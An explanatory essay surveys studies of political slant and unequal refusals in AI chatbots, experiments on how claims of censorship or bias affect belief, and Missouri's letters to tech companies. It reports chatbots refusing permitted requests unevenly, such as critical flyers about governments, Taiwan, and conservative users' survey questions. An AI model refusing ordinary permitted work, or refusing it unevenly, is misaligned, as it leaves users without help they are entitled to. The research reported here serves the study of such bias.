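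In June 2026, the Washington Post adapted these questions to test newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in at most 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post repeated each question five times and found the results fairly stable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports left-only shares of 70 percent for DeepSeek, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok and 7 percent for Gemini. The left-only share was 50 percent for Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab promotes as conservative.

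OpenAI and Google both told the Post that they couldn't reproduce its findings, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't resemble normal use. That objection has some merit, because a 30-word limit pushes a model to choose one argument, and Claude normally has room to add context. But Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers under the same limit, so brevity can't be the whole explanation. The Post published its code, so others can check who is right.

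Other tests agree more on the direction of bias than on its size. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test in which chatbots filled in a questionnaire for election candidates, and all of them landed at the centre or to the left of it. Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, also found that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left. But according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers leaned mainly right, whereas the Post found that Grok gave more left-only than right-only answers. The results evidently depend heavily on the choice of questions and scoring rules.

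A refusal may have nothing to do with political slant. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving seven chatbots political quizzes, which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. If a chatbot declines to pick a side on every question, a screenshot of one refusal would be weak evidence of which side it favours. Fisher and colleagues point out that a chatbot becomes biased if it refuses on one side only.

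### Measurements of unequal refusal

Tests of slant can miss unequal refusals because they usually score the content of an answer, and a refusal has none. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examined this gap. In one of its datasets, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts in a North Korean version and 33 of 60 in an American version, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. Researchers who scored only the remaining text would have missed a large difference in treatment.

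The Oversight Board's study is the largest of these tests to focus on criticism of governments. In March 2026 its researchers gave ten models from six companies seven prompts about leaders and institutions in ten places, and collected 13,524 responses. Five of the places, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, including Chile and the United States, have no such laws or don't enforce them. When asked for a critical flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14 percent of requests about the permissive places and 34 percent about the restrictive ones.

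Refusal rates varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent of requests about permissive places and 59 percent about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0 and 30 percent, while Grok 4 Fast refused nothing in either group. The Board's text and one of its tables conflict on the rates for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so those figures are less reliable. The researchers counted evasions, such as a "satirical" poem with no criticism in it, as refusals. They also tested the underlying models with optional filters switched off, so users of the companies' apps may see different rates.

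The best argument that this disparity isn't bias is that a flyer against the Thai king can put someone in prison, unlike one against the British king. The models' responses often mentioned such risks, and flyers were generally refused more often than limericks, which fits a concern about what might happen to protesters. But the requests came from Australia, where neither flyer would be illegal. Some responses also cited a general policy against criticising world leaders, although the same models then criticised Trump.

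Taiwan is the hardest case for that defence. It protects free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for criticism of its authorities, against 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Neither local law nor danger to protesters explains the higher rate. The model may have learned to treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive, but the Board says it could not determine the cause.

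Macmillan-Scott and colleagues varied the user instead of the subject. They wrote short biographies for 2,700 imaginary people, placed each one before questions from national election surveys, and asked for an answer on a five-point scale. Three models refused conservative users noticeably more often than liberal ones:

| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
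| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

The column for neutral users provides a baseline for the other two. Llama 3.1 refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so its gap seems to come more from refusing liberals less than from refusing conservatives more. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, which suggests that any declared ideology made it more cautious, and a conservative one most. Only Llama 4 Scout follows the simple pattern that a conservative critic would expect.

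The question stayed the same while the biography changed, so it is hard to think of a relevant fact that would justify these gaps, and they look like bias rather than just disparity. They don't look industry-wide, though. The other open-weight models with usable data refused less than 1 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent, with no large gap between any groups of users. The set-up was also artificial, since few people introduce themselves with a biography and then demand a rating from one to five. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 percent of the questions on abortion, far more than its ordinary users would be likely to see.

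*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) examines requests that a model ought to refuse. It combines 800 templates for hateful or demeaning text with 41 target groups, making 32,800 prompts. The older models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, refused most often when the target was Jewish or Muslim, and Christians and atheists were consistently among the three least protected religious groups. These models refused prompts targeting Mexicans more often than prompts targeting Americans, Canadians or the French. Most of them also refused more often when the target was transgender people than when it was men or women, although GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

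These results support a familiar complaint, that chatbots will insult some groups but not others. If the better-protected groups face more abuse, that might justify extra care in borderline cases, but it hardly justifies writing an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology, as one model did. A campaigner who posts only the refusal and calls for the model to stop refusing has found a real disparity, but the remedy here is to refuse more of the attacks on the less protected groups.

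### Chinese models and the evidence for intent

The case that AI models refuse political questions by design is strongest for models from China, largely because of evidence outside the models' answers. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. Regulators audit the results, and in 2025 they publicly described how named companies had improved their filtering of politically sensitive content.

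Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested whether the answers fit these rules. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, each in 100 separate conversations. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and about 22 percent of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

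Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English to test whether Chinese models refuse more because they learn from Chinese text, which decades of censorship have shaped. Switching language made some difference, but it was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models, which suggests that the training text isn't the main cause. The gap between Chinese and American models also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. Weaker technology or different customers would have produced a gap there too. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM was the only one from before the rules took effect and had the lowest refusal rate, though a single model is weak evidence.

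Pan and Xu stress that they only observed a pattern and can't prove that regulation caused it. Still, the law requires the companies to restrict political content, and the refusals occur where you would expect given the law. When Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in six languages, refusals and omissions mostly concerned figures who matter to the developer's home audience, which is compatible with Pan and Xu's finding.

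The evidence of intent is much weaker for American companies. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but denied wanting it to refuse to show any group. The Decoder suggests that someone deliberately adjusted Grok, because its only right-wing answer, on transgender rights, matches Musk's public position. That is a reasonable basis for suspicion, but a single answer that agrees with the owner could have other causes.

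### The companies' own evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025. Both reported low rates of bias, but outsiders can check one test much more fully than the other.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including refusing a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec. Such refusals were rare. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. The models' objectivity depended partly on a question's emotional charge and political slant, and charged liberal questions reduced it more than charged conservative ones did.

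OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that 1 percent of political responses showed signs of bias. OpenAI didn't report what share of responses are political, so readers can't calculate the actual rate.

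Critics complain that outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's results, and on the published evidence they are right. OpenAI released a few sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, but *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that the company did not specify who wrote the questions. Outsiders also can't rerun the estimate from real conversations, because those conversations are private. There is a good reason to keep them private, but it means the public has to trust OpenAI's estimate without being able to check it.

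The same criticism doesn't fit Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which released its questions and grading instructions along with the results. The study used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same task from opposite political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66). Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for Opus, 3 percent for Sonnet and almost none for Grok.

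An overall refusal rate can't reveal a disparity, because a 5 percent rate may be spread evenly or fall entirely on one side. The even-handedness score partly covers this, since a pair with one refusal should fail. The results also call for care because a Claude model graded its own family, and the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which asks for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic checked the grading with GPT-5, which agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that some disagreements arose because Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers were comparable in substance and quality.

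Academic researchers have shared more of their work. Bućan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, released their prompts, analysis scripts and all 63,700 raw answers, so anyone can recompute their figures without paying to run the models again. Raw answers are particularly useful for studying refusals because a sceptic can recount the refusals under a different definition, and because the answers record the behaviour of a model that the company may since have changed.

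### Unequal refusals from unequal requests

A model can refuse one party's supporters more often without treating any request unfairly. Suppose it refuses 90 percent of requests to write false claims about how to vote and 1 percent of everything else, no matter who is asking. If such claims make up 10 percent of what party A's supporters request and 2 percent of what party B's supporters request, the model will refuse A's supporters 9.9 percent of the time and B's 2.8 percent. This gap is close to the one in the biased model described earlier, even though this model applies the same rule to both groups.

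Mosleh and colleagues (2024) argue that a social media platform that applies one rule to everyone can still penalise one political side more, if people on that side share more of the misinformation that the rule forbids. A difference in suspensions therefore doesn't by itself show that the platform was biased. Fisher and colleagues cite this work when they argue that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so an AI model that treats every viewpoint equally might have to repeat worse information.

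This explanation can account for differences in a company's logs, or in the refusals that people collect and post, because users choose those requests. It can't explain differences in a well-made paired test, where the researcher writes both halves. The conservative and liberal users in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment asked identical questions, so what conservatives tend to ask can't explain the gap.

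Applying a rule evenly doesn't make it fair. A ban on "misinformation" would be partisan if it covered only one party's errors. To defend the ban, a company has to show that people on both sides would accept its idea of what is false, or at least that it applies the same standard of evidence to claims that favor each side.

People who expect a chatbot to censor them are likely to test it more often and with more inflammatory requests. If a model refuses 2 percent of all prompts, whatever their content, a group that sends 10,000 test prompts will collect about 200 refusals, and a group that sends 1,000 will collect about 20. With so many more screenshots of refusals, members of the first group may sincerely conclude that the model is biased against them.

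### How much of the grievance is accurate

American conservatives have good evidence for their claim that most leading chatbots have leaned left in their answers. Several research teams found this lean using different methods, and many Democrats see it too. Gemini's results in the Post's test suggest that the lean is not inevitable, and the models change so quickly that any particular percentage goes out of date within months.

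Some models refuse conservatives more often in some conditions. Llama 4 Scout did so in the biography experiment, but most other models there seldom refused anybody. A conservative who generalises from one chatbot to "AI" is therefore overreaching, as is a company that answers a complaint about one chatbot with an industry average.

People with other politics also have accurate complaints. Critics of the Chinese, Saudi and Thai governments can point to some of the largest and best-documented gaps in refusals. The evidence partly supports the claim that chatbots avoid the war in Gaza. Llama 3.1 8B refused 59 percent of the survey questions about the war, more than on any other topic, but Claude Haiku 5.5 refused only 4.5 percent.

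Critics most often go beyond their evidence when they accuse developers of deliberate censorship. The accusation is well supported for Chinese models, because Chinese law requires censorship. Critics of American developers have mostly shown disparities and then assumed a motive. One-sided refusals can arise without anyone intending them, though the developer is still responsible for fixing the bias.

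## Whether claims of censorship and bias persuade people

An accusation can persuade people even when the evidence for it is thin. Someone who posts a chatbot's refusal often accuses the company of suppressing something and its chatbot of being biased. Recent experiments give little support to the idea that people find a statement more believable when they hear that a company suppressed it. There is better evidence that people find a chatbot less believable when they hear that it favours the other side.

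### Reactance and the appeal of banned things

The main psychological reason to expect censorship to backfire is reactance, the urge to resist when a person feels that someone is taking away a freedom. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of psychological research, describes people in this state as motivated to keep or restore the threatened opinion or behaviour. They may also want the forbidden thing more.

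In a well-known example from 1972, Florida's Dade County, which includes Miami, banned products containing phosphates, and some residents smuggled in phosphate detergent from neighbouring counties. According to *Counterfinality*, a psychology paper that retells the case, people in Miami rated the detergent as better at cleaning clothes than did people in Tampa, where the ban didn't apply. The result fits reactance, but Miami residents may also have noticed that the substitutes cleaned less well.

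In the early 1970s, psychologists ran experiments that came closer to censorship. They told participants to expect a speech that took a certain position, then told some of them that someone had censored it. Those participants moved further towards the speech's position than the others did. They hadn't heard the speech, so the shift must have come from learning that it was censored. Reactance is one explanation. Another is that people who dislike a censor take the opposite side, which could apply to anyone who already dislikes an AI company.

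These participants had lost something they expected to get, much like a person whose chatbot declines a request. Most people who see a complaint about censorship online haven't lost anything, because the post usually lets them read the supposedly suppressed claim in full. Reactance is therefore a much weaker reason to expect an effect on them.

### Adding a complaint of censorship to a false message

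Kuru and Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites*, tested complaints of this kind on 900 adults in Singapore in January 2024. Most participants read a false message about the dangers of COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food, and a control group read about the rules of baseball. Some versions of the false message included invented statistics, such as a correlation across 164 countries between vaccination and deaths. Some ended with a paragraph complaining, partly in capital letters, that social media and drug companies were censoring these "inconvenient truths". The complaint was about companies rather than the government, which makes it more like complaints about chatbots.

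Kuru and Zhang found that the complaint made the messages slightly less credible, by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, while invented statistics raised credibility by 0.074. They had expected the complaint to make the messages more convincing, because earlier research had found that people identify more with conspiracy theorists who claim to be victims of discrimination. The complaint had no detectable overall effect on how dangerous participants thought the vaccines or the food were, or on whether they intended to use them.

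In an earlier pilot study with 1,225 people, also in Singapore, including a complaint of censorship in a message made people less willing to share it on social media. But fewer than a quarter of those shown the complaint later picked it out from a list of possible features, so many may not have noticed it.

The drop in credibility in the main experiment may have come more from the posts' style than from their claim of censorship. Kuru and Zhang used capitals and exclamation marks to imitate real posts, so they can't separate the effect of the accusation from the effect of its style. A calm post with a screenshot might be more credible. Singapore also has high public trust in institutions, and people who trust the authorities may take a removal as a sign that the message was false.

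A minority may also react in the opposite way to the average. Kuru and Zhang looked separately at people who scored high on "scientific populism", the belief that self-serving elites control science and suppress dissent. Among these people, the invented statistics were associated with lower intentions to get vaccinated when the message included a complaint of censorship. Without the complaint, the same statistics were associated with higher intentions, which is hard to explain. Kuru and Zhang call the result provisional because it remained statistically significant after one correction for the number of tests they ran, but not after a stricter one.

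### Why the same claim divides people

Other studies have found that the response depends on politics. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, describes three by the psychologist Victoria Parker and colleagues, which appeared in the Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin under the title *Alluring or Alarming?*

Parker's team first showed 1,000 liberals and conservatives three headlines about COVID-19, on its possible laboratory origin, alternative treatments and the risks of vaccines. Some participants saw headlines that promised information "NO ONE is allowed to talk about", and others saw neutral versions. Liberals found the "forbidden" headlines less attractive and less believable than the neutral ones. Conservatives found both kinds attractive and believable, and more so than liberals did. The claim of censorship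 therefore widened the gap between the groups mainly by putting liberals off. It doesn't seem to have made conservatives believe the headlines more.

In a second study, the team asked 390 people what they would conclude if someone censored information on these topics. Liberals generally took censorship as a sign that the information was false or harmful, while conservatives thought it meant powerful people were hiding something valuable.

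Both conclusions can be reasonable, depending on what each person believes about censors. Suppose one reader thinks that platforms suppress 20 percent of false claims on a subject and 2 percent of true ones. For that reader, the news that a platform suppressed a claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 0.1. If the reader had given the claim a 50 percent chance of being true, that chance falls to about 9 percent. A second reader, who thinks that platforms suppress 20 percent of true claims and 2 percent of false ones, gets a ratio of 10, and the chance rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

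Parker's last study is more worrying because it measured mistakes. The team gave 973 people an invented article with figures on vaccine risk. Readers who worked out the proportions could see that vaccination didn't make severe symptoms more likely. Conservatives whose headline presented the information as censored were more likely to draw the wrong conclusion than conservatives who saw a neutral headline or liberals who saw either one. A claim of censorship may make some people check evidence less carefully, even if it doesn't make the headline more believable.

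All the topics were claims about COVID-19 that appeal more to conservatives, as Kara-Yakoubian notes. So the studies can't show whether conservatives respond differently to censorship in general, or whether people on each side respond this way when the supposedly censored claim suits them. A test with suppressed reports from Gaza, for example, might find the opposite split.

Many refused requests don't involve a claim that a refusal could make more believable. When ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Trump, the refusal didn't suggest that it was hiding a fact about him. A refusal is more likely to affect belief when the question is factual, as when the America.gov chatbot stopped answering questions about fraud in the 2020 election. Someone who already suspected fraud could read that refusal as a cover-up, while someone who accepted the chatbot's earlier answer could read it as political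 interference.

### Telling people that a chatbot is biased

For most refusals, it is more useful to ask how an accusation of bias affects the chatbot's own credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among academic economists, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a US citizen. The researchers chose beliefs that don't all suit the same party.

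Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) in a conversation where each side sent three messages. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as possible without making up evidence. Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation.

Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. The control group saw only a waiting screen. Another group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. In a third group, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards progressive material, and Democrats read that it leaned towards conservative material.

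The last group read the same text plus facts about OpenAI's Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to help re-elect Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump.

| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief | Persuasion lost |
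|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | 1.20 points | – |
| General warning about AI bias | About the same | None detectable |
| Warning of bias against own party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| Same warning, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 points | 28% |

The margins of error are fairly wide, with the 95 percent confidence interval for the stronger warning running from 16 to 40 percent. ChatGPT still changed many minds after the stronger warning, but the share of participants who reversed their view completely, either by dropping the mistaken belief or by switching to the economists' statement, fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

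The general warning made no detectable difference, so reminding people that AI can be biased isn't enough. ChatGPT lost influence when participants heard that it was biased against their own side. The details about Altman seem to have added little, since the shorter warning reduced its influence nearly as much.

Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. The warnings made both groups more suspicious and largely closed that gap. They reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no clear sign that the effect depended on how partisan people were, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they had trusted AI beforehand.

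The facts about Altman and the photographs of him were genuine, but by choosing which ones to show, the researchers could make the same company look Democratic or Republican. Either impression made its chatbot less persuasive. Someone who publishes only the refusals that hurt one party is making a similar selection. Most tests find that ChatGPT's answers lean left, yet Democrats who heard that it leaned right also became harder to persuade, so an accusation of bias can evidently reduce a chatbot's influence even when it is inaccurate.

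The stronger warning reduced the conversation's persuasiveness more than it damaged AI's general reputation. Participants rated the conversation 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, while their trust in AI chatbots to give reliable information fell by 0.10. If trust follows a bell curve, that fall would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again fell by 0.20, and support for politicians using AI to research policy fell by 0.24.

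The experiment measured the effects of one message within minutes, so it can't show whether repeated accusations over months would do more harm to trust or whether people would get used to them.

Whether the loss of persuasion is bad depends on what the chatbot is arguing for. In this experiment, people who had read a warning kept more of their mistaken beliefs, but the same warning would have protected them if ChatGPT had been spreading falsehoods.

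### Why participants argued

DiGiuseppe and Robison examined the transcripts to see whether participants who distrusted ChatGPT had typed only a few words and waited for the conversation to end. If participants treated the warning as a reason to discount whatever ChatGPT wrote, they should have put in less effort and written less. If the warning instead motivated them to defend their party, they should have dismissed ChatGPT's evidence or made counterarguments.

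To measure this, the researchers counted words and had another AI model, GPT-5 mini, compare pairs of transcripts. For each pair, it judged which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate task, which was more dismissive. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons per task. A statistical model then turned the results into scores, much as a league can rank players from match results.

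Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more than the control group, but there was little evidence that they were more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the best explanation is motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in a way that protects one's loyalties. On this account, the warning turned a discussion of rent control into a dispute with the other party. People in a dispute want to answer their opponent's points, which takes more effort than ignoring them.

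The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised the warning, not whether participants argued. Arguing may have helped participants resist ChatGPT, or those who remained unconvinced may have argued more because they had more to object to.

The survey also doesn't show that people who think a chatbot is biased will keep using it, because the researchers paid participants to complete the survey and leaving would have lost them money. Ordinary users can close the window or switch to a competitor's chatbot. Some may prefer to stay and argue, though, which could produce new refusals that they could post.

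### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments showed people a provoked refusal. The researchers randomised messages about censorship or bias: Kuru and Zhang used an angry complaint, Parker's team used headlines, and DiGiuseppe and Robison used a calm explanation in a survey. Studies of how users react to the wording of refusals come closer because they involve refusals, but they measure the reactions of the person who made the request, not of people who later see the screenshot.

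A screenshot could be more persuasive than any of these messages, because it looks like direct evidence and often comes from a friend or a political ally. It could also be less persuasive, because some readers will suspect a stunt and others will think the chatbot was right to refuse. A screenshot that shows a refusal for one party and an answer for the other suggests much the same thing as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings, so it would probably make the chatbot less persuasive too. But nobody has measured by how much, and their 28 percent figure applies only to the warnings.

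### An experiment that would close the gap

Researchers could test this directly with real refusals. They would first run 100 paired prompts about the two American parties on a chatbot, and pick out one pair in which it refused only the Republican request and one in which it refused only the Democratic request. They would then recruit supporters of both parties and randomly show each person one of the following:

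- an unrelated post
- a post in which the chatbot refuses the requests about both parties
- a post in which it refuses only the request about the participant's own party
- the same one-sided post, in which the poster admits to having fished for a refusal
- the same one-sided post, with the results of all 100 pairs added
- DiGiuseppe and Robison's written warning, for comparison

Participants would next estimate how often the chatbot refuses requests about each party, and say whether they think the company intended any difference. They would decide whether to share the post and choose one of several chatbots for a later task. Finally, they would have the same conversation about economics as in the original experiment. A second survey a month later would show whether any distrust had lasted.

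Showing people the full results is the best way to test whether they read too much into a screenshot. Readers who had already allowed for hidden attempts should barely change their estimates when they see all 100 pairs. Readers who had taken the screenshot at face value should become much less suspicious if the chatbot treated the parties alike overall. If they stay just as suspicious, selective reporting is not the only problem. The poster's admission would instead test whether people care that someone provoked the refusal.

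Researchers could measure this more exactly with a short puzzle that describes the fair and biased models from the earlier example and asks how likely it is that a one-sided screenshot came from the biased model, if both were equally likely at the start. The right answer is 83 percent if the poster ran one pair and had promised to publish it, but 54 percent if the poster ran 100 pairs looking for a one-sided refusal. People who give about the same answer in both cases are ignoring how the screenshot was selected.

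The experiment should also include people who get a refusal themselves. Researchers could ask participants to request something harmless from a chatbot, and secretly instruct it to refuse half of them. Those who are refused are more likely to feel reactance than people who only see a screenshot of a refusal. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in trust of 0.10 standard deviations, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 9,400 for the six kinds of post. If they also measured trust beforehand, and people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.8, about 565 per group would be enough. A study with 100 people per group would probably miss an effect of this size, and readers might wrongly take the result as proof that provoked refusals don't reduce trust.

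## How chatbot tests become political pressure

Complaints about chatbots can have political effects even if they persuade few ordinary readers, because only one official needs to act on them. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general acted on one such complaint just over two weeks after a campaign group put a question to six chatbots. Both published what they did, so anyone can trace the complaint from the prompt to the attorney general's letter.

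### One question for six chatbots

The Media Research Center (MRC) campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media. On 23 June 2025 it gave six chatbots the same instruction: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." MRC Free Speech America (2025), the group's project on technology companies, reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Donald Trump last, while Grok and DeepSeek put him first. Microsoft's Copilot declined to rank anyone.

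This test is better evidence than most screenshots. MRC published the prompt and the date, used the same words with every chatbot, and reported the two rankings that favoured Trump. But it gave only one result per chatbot and no rule for scoring bias. It also publishes so many tests that readers can't know how many other questions produced nothing worth reporting. MRC probably didn't choose the subject at random, since its vice president testified about antisemitism to a House subcommittee the next day (Schneider, 2025, *Corporatized Antisemitism*).

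If the five chatbots that answered had each ranked the presidents at random, the chance that all five would put Trump either first or last would be 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. More likely, they understood the question differently. Grok and DeepSeek cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and his signing of the Abraham Accords between Israel and Arab states. The Jewish news agency JTA put the question to ChatGPT. According to its article *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, ChatGPT cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock", and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. Someone who judges presidents by their support for Israel and someone who judges them by their rhetoric could agree on all these facts and still put Trump at opposite ends of the list.

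Some of the answers were poor. Meta AI ranked Joe Biden first, even though its answer reported finding "no direct information" about his stance. It ranked Trump last for "overreach", citing his threat to Harvard's tax exemption over allegations of antisemitism. MRC had good reason to object, but it overstated its results. In a post reproduced by the Washington Examiner, it said that three chatbots had "claimed President Trump was the most anti-Semitic" of the five. Meta AI's stated reason for ranking him last was nearly the opposite, that he had gone too far in opposing antisemitism.

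### The letters from Missouri

On 9 July the office of Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Microsoft. Bailey also announced letters to Google, OpenAI and Meta. The complaint came from MRC's post, which the Missouri Attorney General (2025) cited in a footnote. MRC later took credit for the investigation, attributing it to this test and to another on Gemini's answers about American history.

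The letter to Microsoft wrongly said that Copilot had ranked Trump "dead last", when Copilot had refused to rank anyone. The letter also complained that one of the six chatbots had refused to answer, but Bailey's office apparently didn't notice that this chatbot was Copilot. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, correctly left Copilot off the list of chatbots that ranked Trump last, but still included it among those that had given "deeply misleading answers".

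| Chatbot | Response to MRC | Letter from Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trump last | Yes |
| Gemini | Trump last | Yes |
| Meta AI | Trump last | Yes |
| Copilot | Refused to rank | Yes |
| Grok | Trump first | No |
| DeepSeek | Trump first | No |

Bailey's office may have written to Microsoft only because it misread the test. Even so, the office treated the chatbot's refusal to rank five presidents as a failure, although refusing treats all five alike. Declining the question did not keep Microsoft out of the dispute, since it got the same letter as companies whose chatbots had answered. The only American company in the test that did not get a letter was Musk's xAI, whose chatbot had ranked Trump first.

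MRC's other tests follow a similar pattern. In one, described in NewsBusters' *Meta, Google, Microsoft, More* (2025), MRC asked six chatbots for the capital of Israel and faulted five for "qualified language", such as mentioning that other countries dispute Jerusalem's status. In July, according to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump*, MRC asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether Trump and other leaders were good at their jobs, which left no room for a balanced answer. In October, MRC Free Speech America (2025) criticised five chatbots because none had "outright condemned" people who call Trump an antisemite or a fascist. A developer can't satisfy such a critic by making its chatbot more cautious, because the critic counts caution as bias too.

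### The consumer-protection argument

Bailey's office relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which forbids false advertising and other deceptive business practices, because he could not order a company to rank Trump higher. The office argued, roughly, that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact and that Missourians spend millions of dollars a year on the companies' services. If the chatbots favour one political side, the argument goes, the companies are deceiving their customers and the attorney general can stop them.

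This could be a good argument against a company that promised strict neutrality while secretly training its chatbot to favour a party. But the letter to Microsoft doesn't quote any advertisement or promise from the company. It also treats the ranking as having an objectively correct answer. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, objects that any ranking of presidents relies on personal values, so it is an opinion and can't be false in the way an advertisement can.

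The office also hinted that Microsoft could lose its immunity over biased answers under Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for much of what other people post on them. Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that this gets the law wrong. Section 230 protection depends on who created the content, not on whether the content is neutral. If a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own content, the company may be liable for it, but only if the answer breaks some other law, which an unflattering ranking of presidents doesn't do.

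Two of the letter's four requests were reasonable questions. One, about intent, was whether Microsoft had a policy of treating people differently because of their politics. The other, about disparity, was whether the company had reason to believe that its algorithms did so in practice. The remaining two were requests for documents. The first covered any suppression of information to produce a "deliberately curated response", which could cover nearly every document about training a language model, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. The second asked Microsoft to explain why its chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably, although the chatbot had not done so.

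Bailey's press release called the letters a "formal demand", but the one to Microsoft asked for "voluntary compliance". Less than two weeks earlier, his office had announced a civil investigative demand over Google's and Meta's treatment of content about firearms (Missouri Attorney General, *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta*, 2025). That is a stronger tool, a formal legal order for information.

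### The First Amendment objection

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes or allows. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused a New York financial regulator of pressing insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its political views. The Court held that a regulator may not use its legal powers to coerce companies into punishing or suppressing someone's speech. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the NRA's account was true and did not decide what the regulator had done.

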